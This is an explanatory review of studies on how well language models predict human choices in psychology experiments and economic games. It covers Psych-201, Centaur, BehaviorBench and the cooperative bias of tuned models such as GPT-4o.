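Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Researchers submitted their own experiments as text in response to a public call. Each transcript records one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants pressed a key to judge whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The model assigns a probability to each response, given everything the participant did earlier in the session.

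The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. An invented example shows how it works. The table gives the probability that three models assign to a participant's actual choices in a public goods game:

| Participant's choice | Base model | Overconfident model | Mistaken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
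| Contribute | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Keep | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Contribute | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Favourite choice correct | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 0.70 gives a penalty of 0.36 points and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. The overconfident model has the worst average because of a single confident mistake.

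For each experiment, the researchers compared a base model with its tuned version by dividing the difference in their average penalties by the standard deviation of the penalties, a measure known as Cohen's d. They then averaged the results. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, a d of 0.20 corresponded to a difference of 0.14 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7. With the same standard deviation here, a d of 0.11 would mean that when the base model gives a choice a 50% chance, the tuned model typically gives it about 46%.

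### Tuned models predict people less well

Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models predicted people worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to process images. The tuned models' usual chat format made their predictions even worse, so the main results come from plain text. These models went through several kinds of post-training, as did the 120 pairs of models that Shapira and colleagues compared, so the effects can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

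The gap between instruction-tuned and base models grew across generations of Qwen:

| Generation | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the growing gap may mean only that the tuned models improved less, not that newer ones predict people worse than older ones did. The small gap in Qwen2 also makes an older, contrary result less surprising. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen compared three versions of GPT-3 on language tasks, such as judging whether sentences are acceptable, in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, and found that human feedback improved the match with people.

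#### Are tuned models just overconfident?

In experiments with a fixed set of options, the researchers found that tuned models' top predictions were correct less often than base models'. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because a model that was only overconfident, like the one in the example, would have the right top prediction as often as the base model. Some of the tuned models' errors must therefore be like those of the mistaken model.

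This means overconfidence can't be the only cause, but it may still account for much of the gap. Researchers could measure how much by adjusting each model's confidence to the level that gives it the best score, then comparing the models again.

#### The social games

Psych-201 covers many topics besides cooperation, including memory, gambling, word associations and visual perception, so its overall averages are only indirect evidence about cooperative bias. The researchers class seven of the roughly 110 studies added since an earlier version of the dataset as economic games, and one of these is a large public goods experiment with punishment.

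Post-training had the smallest effect on economic games. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news article on the study, gives averages of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks. The average for economic games may be low because it combines opposite effects. Two of the seven studies appear to be the sources of Shapira and colleagues' repeated and one-round matrix games, and base models did better on the repeated games while tuned models did better on the one-round games.

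A tuned model can have a cooperative bias even when the average effect is small. Suppose people cooperate half the time and the model always predicts 64%. Its average penalty is then 0.04 points higher than if it predicted 50%, which is an effect of about 0.06 if the standard deviation is 0.7. A bias of 14 percentage points would matter a great deal in a simulation. However, the direction of the bias can't be determined from the score, because predicting 36% would give the same penalty.

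### Adding personal details

Many participants in Psych-201 also reported facts about themselves. The researchers put these before the transcript as a short question-and-answer interview covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and, where available, information from questionnaires. They then measured whether each model predicted that participant's responses better with the interview than without it.

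Personal details in the prompt made almost no difference to how well the models predicted behaviour. The effects ranged from −0.02 for the tuned Llama 3.2 3B to 0.02 for the base Llama 3.1 70B, where positive numbers mean better predictions. The details didn't help in experiments on development either, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This seems to conflict with the studies in which measured traits, interviews and life stories made groups of agents more realistic. Part of the explanation is that a difference between groups can matter for a population but barely help to predict individuals. Suppose half the participants are older and contribute 60% of the time, while the younger half contribute 50% of the time. A model given only the overall rate of 55% has an average penalty of 0.688. Adding each person's age group lowers the penalty to 0.683, an improvement of less than 1%, but a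 researcher simulating the effect of an ageing population would need the ten-point difference.

That doesn't explain everything, because a model's log-likelihood also improves when it gets the overall rate right. In Park and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 98% of agents built from demographic details cooperated, compared with 75% of those built from interviews and 64% of people. If each agent rate were used as the predicted probability of cooperation for every participant, the average penalty would be 1.42 for the demographic rate and 0.68 for the interview rate. A correction of that size would have been obvious in Psych-201 even if the personal details had been no help in predicting who cooperates.

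Three differences between the studies probably explain why no such improvement appeared:

- The models in Psych-201 saw each participant's earlier responses. After 50 rounds of a game, someone's past choices are far more informative than their age.
- Few of the experiments were social dilemmas, so there was less cooperative bias to correct.
- A short list of facts contains much less than a two-hour interview.

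The result is therefore strong evidence against using brief personal details to predict individuals whose past choices are already in the prompt, but much weaker evidence against using interviews to simulate a population from scratch.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur was instead trained on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. They gave the model whole transcripts but trained it only to predict the human responses.

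For participants whose data the researchers had kept out of training, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. The typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice was therefore about 64% for Centaur and 56% for Llama. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

These participants took part in the same experiments as those in the training data, so new tasks are a harder test. On a study of logical reasoning, a subject Binz and colleagues had left out of training, the penalty fell from 1.92 to 1.65. They also report that Centaur captured human behaviour in repeated economic games outside its training data. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, the average effect was 0.28 in its favour, with a standard error of 0.10. Several of the 2025 tests reappear in Psych-201, so the two results may not be fully independent. Still,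 the Psych-201 gain is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, and post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

#### Smaller models and new tasks

On new tasks, the benefit of training on human choices seems to depend on the model's size. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. All fourteen beat Qwen3 14B, the study's best base model without this training, on new participants in familiar experiments. Only three beat it on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were not in the training data. This is a demanding comparison because most of the fourteen are much smaller than Qwen3 14B, but a researcher with a new experiment may still do better with a larger base model than with a small one trained on human choices.

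Oh and Gobet also tested whether such models merely continue a participant's pattern of choices, an explanation that had not been ruled out for the base models' success in repeated games. In 27 experiments, they kept the earlier choices in the transcript but replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received with generic wording. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and left them worse than chance. The models therefore rely heavily on the content of the task, at least in experiments like those they were trained on.

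#### Predicting a choice and making one

A simulated participant has to act without a human record to follow. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this by feeding Centaur's own choices back into its prompt. In one task, the first of two options paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds switched. People usually notice and change their choice within several rounds. Centaur changed only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B adapted better, even though Centaur had predicted other players' choices in this task more accurately. (Those players were simulated with a simple learning rule and were not people.)

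For example, predicting that a player will repeat their last choice is often accurate, but an agent that follows this rule never switches. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it would keep cooperating with a partner who had started to defect, or keep defecting against one who had stopped.

The evidence on Centaur's own play is mixed. In a gambling task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people. People explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not do so in the same task. Neither group had Centaur play a social dilemma against other agents, so its cooperation rate is unknown.

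Binz and colleagues tested Centaur's expectations about other players with a study of four economic games, in which participants had to predict the moves of either real people or an artificial agent. In the role of a participant, Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Its expectations are evidently suited to human players, but a player can correctly predict that another person will cooperate and still defect.

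### Individuals and populations in economic games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test on social games. It uses records from the teaching platform MobLab, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, along with personality surveys and other tasks. It scores 20 models on how well they match individual responses and the distribution of responses across a population. Centaur ranked second on distributions and 18th on individuals.

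The table shows results only for the games. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The first column compares the distribution of simulated first moves with the distribution of human first moves. For the other two columns, the models saw a person's earlier rounds and predicted the next round.

| Model | First moves: distance from human distribution | Next move: error per person | Next move: distance from human distribution |
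|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 16.9 | 23.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 11.5 |

Centaur did better than Llama 3.3, a tuned relative of its base model, in all three columns. But DeepSeek V3.2, an ordinary assistant, matched Centaur on first moves and beat it on next moves. Sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 2 on first moves, so every model is far from the human distribution. The distances don't show whether the models were too generous or too selfish.

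Centaur's main advantage is that its responses are more varied. Across all the benchmark's tasks that measure distributions, the spread of its responses was 93% of the human spread, compared with 53 to 70% for the six general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues compared it with. Agents were also too similar to each other in the network experiments and in Park and colleagues' games.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B on 649,394 examples from the same kinds of sources as the benchmark. Both models improved by 46 to 63% on distributions but by only 4 to 12.3% on individuals. Like adding interviews, training on human data seems to help more with populations than with particular people. Since the training and test data came from the same kinds of sources, the experiment can't show whether the gains would carry over to an unfamiliar game.

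### Training GPT-4o on calculated choices

Training on examples that no person produced can also change how a model plays. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first compared GPT-4o with 112 human participants from an earlier experiment. (These researchers are a different group from the one that reviewed generative agent-based models.) The comparison used a trust game, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each game had six versions with different payoffs.

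The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train two new versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked solutions to the prisoner's dilemma. For the first, a formula chose whatever earned the player the most points. For the second, it gave equal weight to those points and to what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, a rule based on Kant's ethics. The table gives averages over the six versions of each game:

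| Decision | People | GPT-4o before | Trained on self-interest | Trained on the moral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
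| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The second row is some of the clearest evidence of cooperative bias in these experiments. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, and the game ends after the second player's move, so neither optimism about the other player nor concern for future rounds can explain cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of these cases, three times as often as people, although doing so lost it between 5 and 45 points. A general preference for cooperative moves can't explain this either, because GPT-4o almost never cooperated after the first player defected.

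GPT-4o also responded little to the payoffs. As they varied, the cooperation rate among people moving first ranged from 18 to 43%, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94 and 100%. GPT-4o's cooperation remained high when the prompt described it as purely self-interested.

Training on self-interest eliminated cooperation after the other player had cooperated, but it didn't make GPT-4o consistently selfish. The calculations in the training examples assumed that 28% of players return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. On those assumptions, a selfish player should cooperate first in only one of the six versions, but the trained model cooperated first in all six. The researchers suspect that their examples included too many games in which a selfish player should cooperate first. The model also rejected every offer of 15 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game, although it received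 only 10 points for rejecting.

The training also didn't make GPT-4o much more like people. On average across the seven decisions in the table, its rates differed from the human rates by 43 percentage points before training, 38 after training on self-interest and 47 after training on the moral rule. The researchers wanted agents that follow a stated set of preferences rather than agents that behave like people.

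A formula calculated the 400 answers from assumptions about other players. These assumptions came from a human experiment and match what its participants expected others to do. The answers are still not grounding in real data, because they would have been the same however the participants themselves had played. Centaur's training examples record what people chose, so a model trained on them can learn how often people return a favour and how much that depends on the stakes.
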